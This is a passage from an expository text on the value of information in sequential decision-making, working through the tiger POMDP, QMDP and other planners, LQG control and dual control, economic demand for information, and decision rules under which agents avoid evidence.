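Here b′ is the agent's belief after taking action a and receiving observation o. The first sum is the agent's expected immediate reward, and the second is the average value of the beliefs it might hold next. An action can therefore be good because it yields immediate reward, leads to a better state, or leaves the agent better informed.

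The first sum is the reward the agent will actually get on average, because the agent computes its beliefs from a correct model, so they match the true probabilities of the states. Kaelbling and colleagues use this to explain why the agent isn't rewarded for merely believing that things are going well.

A plan for a fixed number of steps specifies a first action, a second action for each possible observation, and so on. Its value from a belief is the average of its values in each state, weighted by the belief, so its graph is a straight line when there are two states and a flat surface when there are more. V(b) is the value of the best plan at each belief, so its graph is the upper edge of all these lines or surfaces. This is the same curve that Ramsey drew, with whole plans in place of single actions, and it is convex for the same reason. It tends to be lowest towards the middle, where the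 agent is most uncertain, and it stays convex when the number of steps is unlimited.

### When a probe is worth its price

Consider a pure probe, an action that reveals something and leaves the state alone. Let b_o be the agent's belief after it observes o. As in Ramsey's diagram, the possible new beliefs average out to the old one:

Σₒ P(o | b) b_o(s) = Σₒ P(o | s) b(s) = b(s)

Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function over several points is at least its value at their average. Therefore:

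Σₒ P(o | b) V(b_o) ≥ V(b)

The difference between the two sides is the probe's value of information, so it can't be negative, just as for a single decision.

The probe may still cost too much. If it costs c and takes up one step, the agent should probe when:

−c + γ Σₒ P(o | b) V(b_o) > the value of the best other action

Delay therefore counts against probing. If the best alternative is to wait one step without penalty, the rule simplifies to probing when γ times the value of information exceeds c.

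Andriotis, Papakonstantinou and Chatzi (2019), in *Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments*, apply this to the upkeep of bridges and other structures, where an engineer can repair and inspect in the same step. When the engineer observes nothing without an inspection, their version of Bellman's equation is:

V(b) = maxₘ [ R(b, m) + γ V(bₘ) + γ maxₖ (VoIₖ − cₖ) ]

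For each maintenance action m, which turns the belief into bₘ, the engineer considers every inspection k, including no inspection, and picks the one with the largest value minus cost, which is zero for no inspection. In one of their examples, a structure has three components that wear out at different rates. Inspecting a component costs 1, a repair costs between 12 and 30, and an inspection identifies the component's condition correctly 90% of the time. In a simulated run of the best policy they found, the engineer inspected the slowest-wearing component about every two years and the fastest-wearing one at almost every step.

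These equations don't reward the agent for learning. R depends only on states and actions, and the engineer's inspections contribute only negative reward. The agent probes because the plan with the highest expected reward includes a probe. Leaving curiosity out of an agent's goal therefore doesn't remove its reason to investigate.

It can also be hard to tell which of an agent's actions are probes. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that almost every action both changes the world and provides information. A robot that stops to ask the way loses time, and one that drives on may learn by crashing that it was in a dead end. In another of their examples, an agent that is fairly sure of a lock's combination might reasonably try it before looking it up. The attempt either opens the lock or shows the agent that it was wrong.

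### The tiger problem

The 1998 paper also gives the standard example of probing. An agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. The agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the door with the prize and -100 for opening the door with the tiger. It can also listen, which gives a reward of -1 and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. After the agent opens either door, the tiger moves behind one of the two at random and the problem starts again.

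At even odds, opening a door is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 100 = −45. If p is the probability that a door hides the prize, opening it is worth 10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100, which exceeds the −1 from listening only when p is above 0.9. An agent with one step left should therefore open a door only if it is more than 90% sure the prize is behind it.

With two steps left, the agent should listen first, whatever it believes about where the tiger is. If it opens a door first, the tiger then moves and the odds are even again, so the best it can do with its last step is listen, for a reward of −1. Listening first is never worse, because the agent can still open the same door and collect the same rewards in the other order, or it can use what it heard to choose differently.

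From even odds, the best two-step plan is to listen both times. After one sound the agent is 85% sure, but opening the door that seems safe still has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. It therefore listens again, for a total of −2. Neither sound affects its actions, since the first can't make opening a door worthwhile and the second comes after the last action. The agent listens only because it must act and listening loses the least.

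With three steps, listening starts to pay for itself. The first two sounds agree 74.5% of the time, and the agent is then 97% sure, so opening a door is worth 6.68. If they disagree, it listens once more. The plan is worth:

−2 + 0.745 × 6.68 − 0.255 × 1 = 2.72

Like each of the investor's two weak forecasts, the first sound is valuable only in combination with a second. A planner that checked only whether the next sound could justify opening a door would miss this value. Bellman's equation accounts for it, because the value of the belief after the first sound includes the option of listening again.

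When the problem goes on indefinitely, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best policy from even odds is to listen until one side has a lead of two, meaning that the agent has heard the tiger there twice more than on the other side. Only the lead matters, because a sound from the left and one from the right cancel out. The agent doesn't have to calculate its belief at all, as long as it keeps track of the lead. Here is how different leads compare, with rewards averaged over a long run and no discounting:

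| Lead before opening | Chance of the prize | Average listens | Net reward per opening | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 1 | −7.5 | −3.75 |
| 2 | 97% | 2.68 | 3.99 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 4.24 | 5.16 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 5.70 | 4.19 | 0.63 |

An agent that had to open only one door, with no deadline, should wait for a lead of three, since this gives the highest net reward per opening. In the repeating problem, extra listening also delays the next prize, so a lead of two is better. With less accurate hearing, the agent would need a larger lead.

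An agent that could see the tiger would open the right door at every step and never listen. When the tiger is hidden, an agent following the best policy listens on 73% of its steps.

### Better observations never lower the best attainable value

Blackwell's ranking of signals carries over from single decisions to POMDPs. If two POMDPs differ only in their observations, and for every action the observation in the second is a garbling of that in the first, then the best attainable value in the first is at least as high as in the second, whatever the agent believes at the start. Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, states the result in terms of costs, and it needs no other assumptions about the model.

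The proof by imitation from the single-decision case still works. When the better-informed agent imitates the other, its states and rewards have the same probabilities as the other agent's, because transitions and rewards in a POMDP depend on the state and the action, not on what the agent has observed.

Noise that enters before the sensor is still an exception. *New Sufficient Conditions for Lower Bounding the Optimal Policy of a POMDP* (Krishnamurthy, 2018) considers polling people in a network where news gets more distorted each time someone passes it on. A poll of people further from the source is noisier, but it may not be a garbling of a poll of people closer to it, so Blackwell's theorem may not rank the two. A condition called Lehmann precision can rank some of these pairs, but it requires more knowledge of the problem, for example that the states have an order, such as from worst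 to best, and that rewards never fall as the state improves.

A signal that never varies is a garbling of every other signal, and every signal is a garbling of the state. The value under hidden state must therefore lie between the values for an agent that observes nothing and one that observes everything. In the tiger problem, an agent that can't hear does best to avoid the doors and lose 1 per step, while an agent that can see gets 10 per step. An agent with imperfect hearing gets 1.08, so even the best use of its hearing closes only about 2 points of the 11-point gap. It loses 8.92 per step because the tiger is hidden, and that is the most it should give up per step to see the tiger.

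Andriotis and colleagues prove the same ordering for structures, with the cost of inspections included. In their three-component example, perfect information would cut costs by about 25% compared with the best blind maintenance policy.

The ordering applies to the best policy, but an agent following a cruder rule may do worse with better observations. Andriotis and colleagues tested rules that choose repairs from the latest reading alone, without a belief. The best such rule was to repair any component that appeared to be in the worst of its three conditions. Its lifetime cost was 665.09 with 96% accurate readings and 665.94 with perfect readings. The difference is tiny but larger than the simulation's margin of error. An engineer with perfect readings could have matched the lower cost by adding the same noise to them, but the rule did not allow this.

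### Planners that ignore what they will learn

Finding the best policy for a POMDP is often impractical. Even the tiger problem has 27 possible two-step plans and more than 14 million four-step plans. Most are useless, and only five of the 27 are ever needed, but an algorithm has to identify the useful ones. Many planners therefore make simplifying assumptions, which can determine whether an agent acts to gather information.

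QMDP, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced, is a well-known example. It first solves the problem as though the agent could always see the state, which gives a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. It then chooses the action with the highest average under the current belief:

maxₐ Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a)

This amounts to assuming that the agent is uncertain now but will know the state from the next step onwards, whatever it does. Probes then have no advantage, because every action is treated as revealing the state. A probe that only gathers information and has a penalty of c always scores exactly c less than waiting with no penalty.

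In the standard tiger problem, this mistake happens to do no harm. At even odds, QMDP compares −1 for listening with −45 for opening a door, plus the same future value in each case, so it listens. It opens a door once the agent is more than 90% sure, which first happens at a lead of two. Its policy is therefore the same as the best one, even though its calculation gives the sounds no value.

Adding an option to do nothing, with a reward of 0, exposes the difference. QMDP now chooses waiting over listening because 0 is better than −1. Waiting reveals nothing, so it keeps waiting and earns 0 forever. The best policy still listens, and earns at least 1.08 per step. An agent that listens in the original problem might be seeking information or just avoiding something worse. Offering it a harmless alternative with a smaller penalty is a better test.

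QMDP can also wait for information that will never arrive. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (Krale, Koops and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that is in one of two states with equal probability. It can guess the state, which ends the problem and earns 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. Or it can wait, in which case the state switches with probability 0.2 and the agent observes nothing. The best policy is to guess at once, for an expected reward of 0.5. But QMDP evaluates waiting as if it will reveal the state, which gives waiting a value of γ. If γ = 0.95, this is more than the 0.5 from guessing, so QMDP would wait forever.

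Replacing QMDP's assumption with one in which the state becomes visible only after a delay makes waiting look less attractive. With the same γ, the values are:

| When the agent is assumed to see the state | Value of waiting |
|---|---|
| After one step | 0.95 |
| One step later than that | 0.76 |
| Two steps later than that | 0.61 |

The second row is a standard method called the fast informed bound, and the third is one that Krale and colleagues introduced. In this example, a reading is still right 80% of the time after one step and 68% of the time after two. Even the third method overvalues waiting, because the agent will never see the state.

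All these methods assume the agent has information that it won't have. Extra information can't lower the best attainable value, so each method gives an upper bound on what the real agent can achieve. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that after a single round of the calculation, starting from the same estimate, the exact result is the lowest, followed by the fast informed bound, QMDP and full observation.

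An overseer could use such a ceiling to bound a restricted agent's performance without working out the agent's best policy. But the ceiling may be too high to be informative. In the tiger problem with γ = 0.95, the value for an agent that sees the tiger is 200. For an agent that can't see it and gives each door even odds, QMDP's estimate is 189, while the true value is about 19.4. The estimate leaves out nearly all of the loss from hiding the tiger because QMDP assumes that the tiger stays hidden for only one step.

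## How probing changes as observation gets worse

As an agent's observations get worse, it first probes more and then stops. An agent that can see the tiger doesn't need to listen for it, while one that hears it faintly may listen many times before opening a door. If its hearing becomes poor enough, listening is no longer worth the effort, so the agent stops, even though it is worse off than before.

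### Worse hearing in the tiger problem

In the standard version of the tiger problem, the agent hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time and opens a door once it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. Kaelbling and colleagues also solved the problem for an agent that hears correctly only 65% of the time. That agent needs a difference of five before it opens a door.

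We can work out how long that takes by treating the lead as a random walk. Each sound moves the lead one step towards the truth with probability p and one step away from it with probability q = 1 − p. The average movement per sound is therefore p − q, and the average number of sounds times p − q must equal the average final lead. The walk ends n steps on the correct side with probability pⁿ/(pⁿ + qⁿ) and n steps on the wrong side otherwise, so:

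average listens = n/(p − q) × (pⁿ − qⁿ)/(pⁿ + qⁿ)

With 85% hearing accuracy and a lead of two, the average number of listens per door opened is 2/0.7 × 0.94, or about 2.7. With 65% accuracy and a lead of five, it is 5/0.3 × 0.913, or about 15.2. The agent with poor hearing listens almost six times as much before opening a door and is still slightly less sure, at 96% instead of 97%.

The second agent also needs more memory. While listening, it has to distinguish nine situations, whereas the first has to distinguish only three: no lead, or a lead of one on either side. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that nobody knows a general limit on how many situations the best policy might have to distinguish in a problem of a given size.

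A lead of five is best for an agent that discounts future rewards fairly steeply, for example with γ = 0.75. Without discounting, a lead of six is slightly better, with an average reward of −0.58 per step compared with −0.62 for a lead of five. Both averages are negative, but the agent carries on because listening forever would give it −1 per step.

### An agent that can walk away

As in the standard version, a harmless alternative makes it clearer whether the agent is seeking information. Suppose it can open one door, once, or walk away with a reward of 0. Listening still costs 1, and there is no deadline and no discounting. The figures below are a new calculation from the random-walk formula, not results from the 1998 paper:

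| Accuracy of hearing | Best policy | Average listens | Expected reward | Loss from not seeing the tiger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Open after one sound | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.95 | Wait for a lead of 2 | 2.2 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.85 | Wait for a lead of 3 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.75 | Wait for a lead of 4 | 7.8 | 0.85 | 9.15 |
| 0.70 | Walk away | 0 | 0 | 10 |

At 75% accuracy, a lead of four makes the agent 98.8% sure, so opening a door is worth 8.66. The listening needed to reach that lead subtracts 7.80 on average, which leaves 0.85. At 70% accuracy, opening a door with the same lead is worth 6.41, but the listening subtracts 9.35. Other leads also produce a net loss at 70%, so the agent leaves without listening.

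At an accuracy of 73.6% the agent listens 8.2 times on average, and at 73.5% it doesn't listen at all. Its expected reward has no such jump, because by that point the information from listening adds barely more reward than the act of listening takes away.

Waiting for a fixed lead is the right kind of rule for this problem. *POMDP Structural Results for Controlled Sensing* (Krishnamurthy, 2017) proves that when an agent must choose between stopping and observing further, the beliefs at which it should stop form a convex set. The same reasoning applies to each door. The expected value of opening a door is a straight line in the agent's belief, and the convex value curve never falls below that line. If the curve meets the line at two beliefs, it must match the line between them. So if opening the left-hand door is best when the agent is 95% sure of it and when it is certain, it is also best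 at 97%.

The last column of the table is also the most reward the agent would give up to see the tiger, and it rises all the way down. When the agent stops listening at 70% accuracy, it would give up more than ever to find out where the tiger is, though an overseer might conclude that it had lost interest. If someone gave it a device that raised its accuracy to 95%, it would start listening again at once. The overseer also can't judge how well the agent hears from a low number of probes, because an agent with excellent hearing and one with hopeless hearing both listen very little.

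### What a restriction needs in order to produce probing

A restriction makes an agent probe only if some action can reveal the hidden fact, the benefit of the answer exceeds the penalty for that action, the agent has time left to use the answer, and the answer could change what the agent does. We can remove each of these conditions in turn for the agent whose hearing is 85% accurate, which normally listens 4.2 times on average.

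If the doors are soundproof, listening reveals nothing and the agent walks away. If the price of listening changes instead, the agent adjusts how much it listens:

| Price per listen | Lead it waits for | Average listens | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 3 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 2.5 | Walks away | 0 | 0 |

A larger penalty for probing and a less accurate sense both leave the agent worse off, but until it gives up, the larger penalty makes it probe less and the lower accuracy makes it probe more. An overseer who wants to weaken an agent without provoking a lot of probing would therefore do better to raise the penalty than to make the probes noisier.

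Now suppose the penalty for each listen is 1 again, but the agent must choose after hearing at most one sound. It doesn't listen, because one sound can't make opening a door worthwhile. If it can hear two sounds before choosing, it listens twice, opens a door if the sounds agree and otherwise walks away, for an expected reward of 2.98.

Finally, suppose that walking away is worth 10, as much as the prize. No sound could make opening a door better than leaving, so the agent leaves immediately.

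The agent doesn't probe in any of these four cases, but not seeing the tiger lowers its reward in only three. With soundproof doors, a penalty of 2.5 for probing, or time for only one sound, it gets 0 instead of the 10 it would get if it could see the tiger. When it gets 10 for walking away, seeing the tiger wouldn't increase its reward.

### Systems in which no action improves the estimate

In the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, one of the most widely studied in engineering, the agent never has a reason to probe, however poor its observations are. The state changes linearly in response to the agent's actions, the costs are quadratic, and the disturbances and sensor errors follow Gaussian distributions.

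Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, gives a small example. The state is a single number, and the controller's belief about it has a variance of 1. The controller pushes the state by u, a random disturbance adds 1 to the variance, and a sensor then reads the state with an error variance of 1. Because the controller knows u, the push shifts its belief without widening it. The variance is 2 before the reading and 2 × 1/(2 + 1) = 2/3 after it, whatever the value of u. The reading therefore provides 0.79 bits of information about the state whether the push is 0 or 2.

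A quadratic cost means that uncertainty doesn't change the best action either. If x̂ is the controller's estimate of the state, Σ is the variance of its belief, and the cost is the square of where the state ends up after the push, then:

E[(x + u)²] = (x̂ + u)² + Σ

The best push is −x̂, exactly as if the estimate were known to be correct. Acting on an estimate this way is called certainty equivalence. The controller can't change Σ. *Linear Quadratic Problems*, a set of lecture notes from Polytechnique Montréal, states that the controller "has no influence on the quality of the estimator". Engineers can therefore design the estimator and the controller separately, a result known as the separation principle.

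Blurring the sensor in an LQG system increases Σ, which worsens the controller's performance and makes it respond more cautiously to each reading, like Touchette and Lloyd's controller, which discounted readings from a noisy sensor. But it produces no probing, because every action leaves the controller equally well informed. Observation still matters in LQG systems. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, apart from degenerate cases, the advantage of using observations over fixing all the actions in advance grows in proportion to the running time.

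Even an agent built to seek information won't probe here. Corva's subject is active inference, an approach in which the agent's objective includes a bonus for the information it expects to gain. Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries had earlier proved that in linear-Gaussian systems this bonus is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices.

Derpich and Yüksel (2022) note in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* that in discrete time the principle also holds for non-Gaussian noise, as long as the system and its sensor are linear. In continuous time, even the standard case involves subtleties that people often overlook, as Georgiou and Lindquist (2011) point out in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*.

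The principle can fail if the sensor works better in some places than in others. In Corva's example, suppose the error variance is 1 + x², so readings get worse further from zero. After a push of 0, the reading still carries 0.79 bits, but after a push of 2, it carries only 0.24. The controller can learn more by keeping the state where the sensor works well, as people do when they walk closer to a sign to read it.

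### Dual control

In the early 1960s, the Soviet control theorist A. A. Feldbaum pointed out that a controller facing an uncertain process has to both steer the process towards its goal and disturb it enough to learn how it responds. He called this dual control.

*Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) studies perhaps the simplest model with this feature. The controller chooses an input u and observes y = θu + noise, where θ is an unknown constant. If the controller's belief about θ has variance P and the noise has variance 1, the observation reduces the variance of the belief to P/(1 + Pu²). The controller therefore learns more about θ the further u is from 0, and learns nothing if u is 0.

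Suppose the controller has two attempts to set u as close as possible to θ, and each time loses the square of its error. It learns only from y. Its initial belief has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. The best guess for the first attempt is 0, but this would teach it nothing for the second. If the noise has variance N, an input of u adds u² to the first loss and makes the second loss 4N/(N + 4u²). The sum is smallest when u² = √N − N/4, or when u = 0 if that expression is negative. This gives the following results, which are again a new calculation:

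| Noise variance | Best first input | Expected total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | ±0.66 | 4.94 |
| 1 | ±0.87 | 5.75 |
| 4 | ±1.00 | 7.00 |
| 9 | ±0.87 | 7.75 |
| 16 or more | 0 | 8.00 |

Here too, probing rises and then falls as noise increases, but it fades out gradually instead of stopping suddenly. With little noise, a small deviation from the best guess reveals almost everything. With more noise, the controller has to deviate further, and beyond a certain point the deviation hurts performance more than the information helps.

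Maynard-Zhang and colleagues find a similar pattern in a system that runs for many steps. In their model, the signal strength of each reading is proportional to the controller's action, so a small action produces a reading that is nearly all noise. A certainty-equivalent controller can get stuck as a result. When it estimates that the state is near zero, it hardly acts, so it learns almost nothing and its next estimate is likely to be near zero too.

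They compare this controller with the best sequence of actions fixed in advance. When readings are informative enough, the certainty-equivalent controller's advantage keeps growing with the running time, because it already learns a good deal from its ordinary actions. When readings are weaker, its advantage stops growing, but a controller that occasionally takes a larger action to get a better reading can still have an advantage that keeps growing. When readings are weaker still, no policy can gain more than a fixed amount, however long it runs. The proofs cover only systems whose state is a single number, and they leave gaps between these three ranges of informativeness.

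The probing controller in their proof takes an extra-large action only when its estimate is close to zero, its uncertainty is close to the maximum and it hasn't probed recently. It also stops probing near the end of the run, when there is little time left to benefit.

A controller that ignores how its actions affect its observations can choose actions that prevent it from observing. Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations*, describe a case in which the standard LQG action exactly cancels the signal in the next reading, so the controller learns nothing from it. Any small change to that action, in either direction, would lower the total cost.

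But an agent that can affect how much it learns doesn't always have a reason to probe. In 1974, Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse argued that certainty equivalence is optimal for every quadratic cost only if the controller's actions have no effect on the accuracy of its estimates. Derpich and Yüksel found an error in this argument and constructed a counterexample, in which the sensor reports nothing on odd-numbered steps and only whether the state is positive or negative on even-numbered steps. The first action affects how useful that report will be, but the action the controller would have chosen anyway, doing nothing, is already the best one for learning.

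Wang and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, learning has no influence on the choice of input exactly when the expected future cost equals the average, over the possible values of θ, of what it would be if θ were known. QMDP, the planner described earlier, makes essentially this assumption about every problem, so it never takes an action just to gain information.

### The demand for information

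Economists have studied the same question as one of supply and demand, with probes as a good that the agent buys. Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, consider a buyer who orders a batch of n independent signals at a price of p each and then makes a decision. As n grows, the buyer's expected utility approaches what it would be with perfect information, and the remaining gap shrinks roughly in proportion to ρⁿ/√n. The number ρ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how poorly a single signal distinguishes the states. When signals are cheap, the buyer orders approximately:

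n ≈ log p / log ρ

Demand for signals rises when their price falls, as it does for most goods, but it also rises when their quality falls. For a sound that is correct with probability a, ρ is 2√(a(1 − a)). At a price of 0.001, the formula gives about 8 sounds at 95% accuracy, 21 at 85% and 48 at 75%. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the proof excludes signals like these sounds, whose evidence comes in equal steps. Lower quality increases demand because a buyer with many good signals is already nearly certain and gains very little from one more, while a buyer with the same number of poor signals still has a lot to learn.

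Moscarini and Smith therefore find the rise in probing but not the fall. Their formula applies only when the price is below a threshold that depends on the signal and the decision, so it can't be used to predict what happens if quality keeps falling at a fixed price.

*The Demand for Information* (Keppo, Moscarini and Smith, 2005) analyzes a decision with two possible states and measures information by its precision, which can vary continuously. As the price of information rises, demand falls and then suddenly drops to zero, because small amounts of information are worth almost nothing. If each signal becomes half as precise and its price stays the same, the price per unit of precision doubles. So a buyer whose signals keep getting worse will eventually stop buying them. Keppo and colleagues also find that demand is highest when the buyer is most uncertain.

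When the agent in the walk-away version of the tiger problem has to choose the number of sounds in advance, as Moscarini and Smith assume, the best number rises and then falls as accuracy drops. If each sound reduces the reward by 1, the agent should choose two sounds at 95% accuracy, four at 85%, five at 80% and none at 75%. An agent that can decide after each sound whether to continue would still listen 7.8 times on average at 75%. Listening is worthwhile for this agent because it can stop as soon as it has heard enough, whereas an agent that chooses in advance also loses reward on sounds it turns out not to need.

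## Agents that can do better by not knowing

The agents in the last section stopped gathering information once it cost more than it was worth. Some agents would refuse information even if it were free, or pay to avoid it. Each of these agents violates a premise of the value-of-information theorem, so they don't refute it. Most of them expect that once they have seen a signal, they will act on it rather than ignore it.

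### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak's alternative to expected utility, called risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For three outcomes, from worst to best:

REU = u₁ + r(P(at least u₂)) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P(at least u₃)) × (u₃ − u₂)

If r(p) = p, the agent maximizes ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², it gives improvements less weight than their probability, so it is more cautious.

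Suppose a cautious investor uses r(p) = p² and faces the earlier venture, which pays 10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Without a forecast, this investor declines and gets 0. A favourable forecast that is right 80% of the time raises the probability of the good state to 6/7. Backing the venture is then worth −20 + (6/7)² × 30 = 2.04, so the investor would back it. Before the forecast arrives, however, the same plan offers an 8% chance of −20, a 44% chance of 0 and a 48% chance of 10:

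−20 + 0.92² × 20 + 0.48² × 10 = −0.77

The investor would therefore pay up to 0.77 not to hear the forecast. The same calculation for other forecasts gives:

| Chance that the forecast is right | Value to an ordinary investor | Value to the cautious investor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | −1.78 |
| 0.80 | 3.2 | −0.77 |
| 0.90 | 4.6 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 6 | 3.6 |

A forecast that is right 70% of the time wouldn't change the investor's decision, so it does no harm. One that is right 75% or 80% of the time would lead the investor to take a risk that looks unacceptable in advance, so Blackwell's ranking fails for this agent. An overseer who reduces the forecast's accuracy from 80% to 70% helps the cautious investor, who has no reason to undo the change. Hiding a perfect forecast still leaves the investor 3.6 worse off and with a reason to look for another forecast.

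In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow explain the conflict with an analogy. A government that cares about equality across the whole country might choose the best tax system for each state separately and still dislike the overall result, because it ignored inequality between states. The cautious investor likewise picks the best act after each forecast, ignoring how much the results vary between forecasts.

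The Allais paradox is one reason to take such an agent seriously. As Pettigrew explains, many people prefer a certain £1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. Maximizing expected utility can't produce both preferences, whatever the money is worth to them. Maximizing risk-weighted utility with r(p) = p² produces both if £5 million is worth twice as much to them as £1 million.

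Critics object that anyone could exploit such an agent by charging it to withhold information. Ahmed and Salow describe two replies, though they don't consider either decisive. The first is that few people meet a bookmaker who knows their preferences this well. The second is that the agent isn't paying for something it could have had for free, because it knows it would choose differently after hearing the information.

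Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, argues that gathering evidence isn't always the best way for an agent to achieve its goals, because the gains from good evidence may not make up for the risk of misleading evidence. Her argument leaves open whether avoiding evidence is bad for the agent's beliefs, even if it is good for its decisions. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), however, argue that if this kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can also be the better choice for someone who cares only about having accurate beliefs.

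### When evidence makes probabilities less precise

An agent may not have a single probability for each event. In an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People usually prefer betting on red to betting on black, which suggests they give black a probability below one third. But they also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow", which suggests they give black a probability above one third. The usual explanation is that they prefer known odds to unknown ones.

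We can represent such an agent with a set of probability distributions, each updated by Bayes' rule. Under a decision rule called gamma-maximin, the agent finds each act's lowest expected utility across the set and picks the act with the highest such minimum.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, describe two urns of ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent doesn't know how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin determines which urn a marble will come from. A bet on black pays 3 if it wins and −1 if it loses, and refusing the bet pays 0. Before learning which urn the coin has picked, the agent gives black a probability of exactly one half, because any surplus of black in one urn means an equal shortage in the other. The bet therefore has an expected value of 1.

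Once the agent knows the urn, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1. The bet's expected utility then ranges from −1 to 3, so a gamma-maximin agent refuses it and gets 0, whichever urn the coin picks. Philosophers call it dilation when every possible answer to a question would make some other probability less precise. The agent can predict this, so it would give up as much as 1 unit of utility to avoid learning which urn it is. Hiding the urn also raises its actual average winnings from 0 to 1, however the marbles are divided, because the agent then takes the bet.

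Learning can also lead such an agent to choose a certain loss. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* gives an example in which a bet pays €1 if a fair coin lands heads and Germany wins the next World Cup, or if it lands tails and Germany doesn't win. Otherwise the bet loses €1. The only alternative is to pay €0.50. The agent's probability that Germany will win ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, but before the agent sees the toss, the fair coin makes the chance of winning the bet one half, so the bet's expected value is €0. Once the agent sees the result, whether heads or tails, the chance of winning the bet ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. The bet's lowest expected value is then −€0.80, so the agent pays the €0.50 instead.

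Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld discussed similar cases in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008). Bradley and Steele examine how such cases depend on the way an agent plans a sequence of choices. They compare the agent to a committee whose members each have one of the distributions. Mrs. Black thinks that urn X holds all the black marbles, so she would bet if the coin picked X and refuse if it picked Y. She would expect 1.5 from learning the urn and 1 from betting without learning it. Mr. White thinks that X holds all the white marbles and would do the opposite, but he too would expect 1.5 from learning the urn. By the ordinary theorem, no member who was going to make the later choice alone could expect learning to do harm.

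The committee would still be wrong to vote for learning on these grounds, because none of its members will control the later choice. They know that the committee will refuse the bet whichever urn it learns about, so learning is worth 0 to all of them. Planning by first predicting one's later choices is called sophisticated choice. A naive agent would assume that its later choice will follow its present wishes, so it would learn the urn and then refuse the bet. If the agent could bind itself to bet whichever urn it was, learning the urn would do no harm.

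The result also depends on the decision rule. Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule that excludes an act only if every distribution in the set favours some other act. Under this rule, an agent who learns the urn may either bet or refuse. For Mrs. Black, learning could lead to an expected result of −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5, depending on what the committee does with each urn. Paying a small fee not to learn would give her slightly less than 1. Neither option is clearly better, so the rule allows both.

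Bradley and Steele prove that this rule never forbids learning free evidence. Whatever a given member would choose after each piece of evidence remains permitted, so learning could lead to the result this member would have achieved alone, which is at least as good as deciding without the evidence. They argue that every plausible rule for imprecise probabilities, including this one, sometimes permits an agent to pay to avoid evidence.

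Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that an agent with a set of distributions can be better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant to what the agent wants to predict. The agent's decision rule matters to an overseer. A gamma-maximin agent will leave the hidden urn alone and do better for it. The permissive rule doesn't determine whether the agent will look at the urn or whether it will bet afterwards, so an overseer can't use it to predict whether hiding the urn will help.

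### When an act is evidence about the state

Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by how good the news would be that one had performed it:

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) u(a, s)

Unlike the theorem's formula, this one lets the probability of a state depend on an act that has no effect on it.

The two formulas rank the choices differently in Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take the opaque box or both. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time whichever choice the agent makes, and utility is proportional to money. Under the evidential formula, taking only the opaque box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000, so the evidential agent takes only the opaque box.

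Skyrms adds an offer to look inside the opaque box before choosing, and assumes that the predictor is just as accurate about people who receive this offer. After looking, the agent knows what the box contains, so its choice is no longer evidence about the contents. It will take both boxes, because that gives it $1,000 more whatever it saw. Looking is therefore a sign that the opaque box is probably empty, and has an expected value of only $101,000. The agent would pay up to $799,000 to keep the box closed.

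An agent that follows causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about, takes both boxes whether it looks or not, so it has no reason to look or to avoid looking. Skyrms shows that the theorem holds for all the main versions of causal decision theory. Pettigrew reports a more general result by Michael Nielsen about theories that evaluate an act by supposing that the agent performs it. The theorem holds for such a theory only if the agent updates by Bayes' rule and the supposition moves each possible world's probability to worlds in which the agent performs the act. Evidential decision theory doesn't move probability this way, so the theorem doesn't hold for it.

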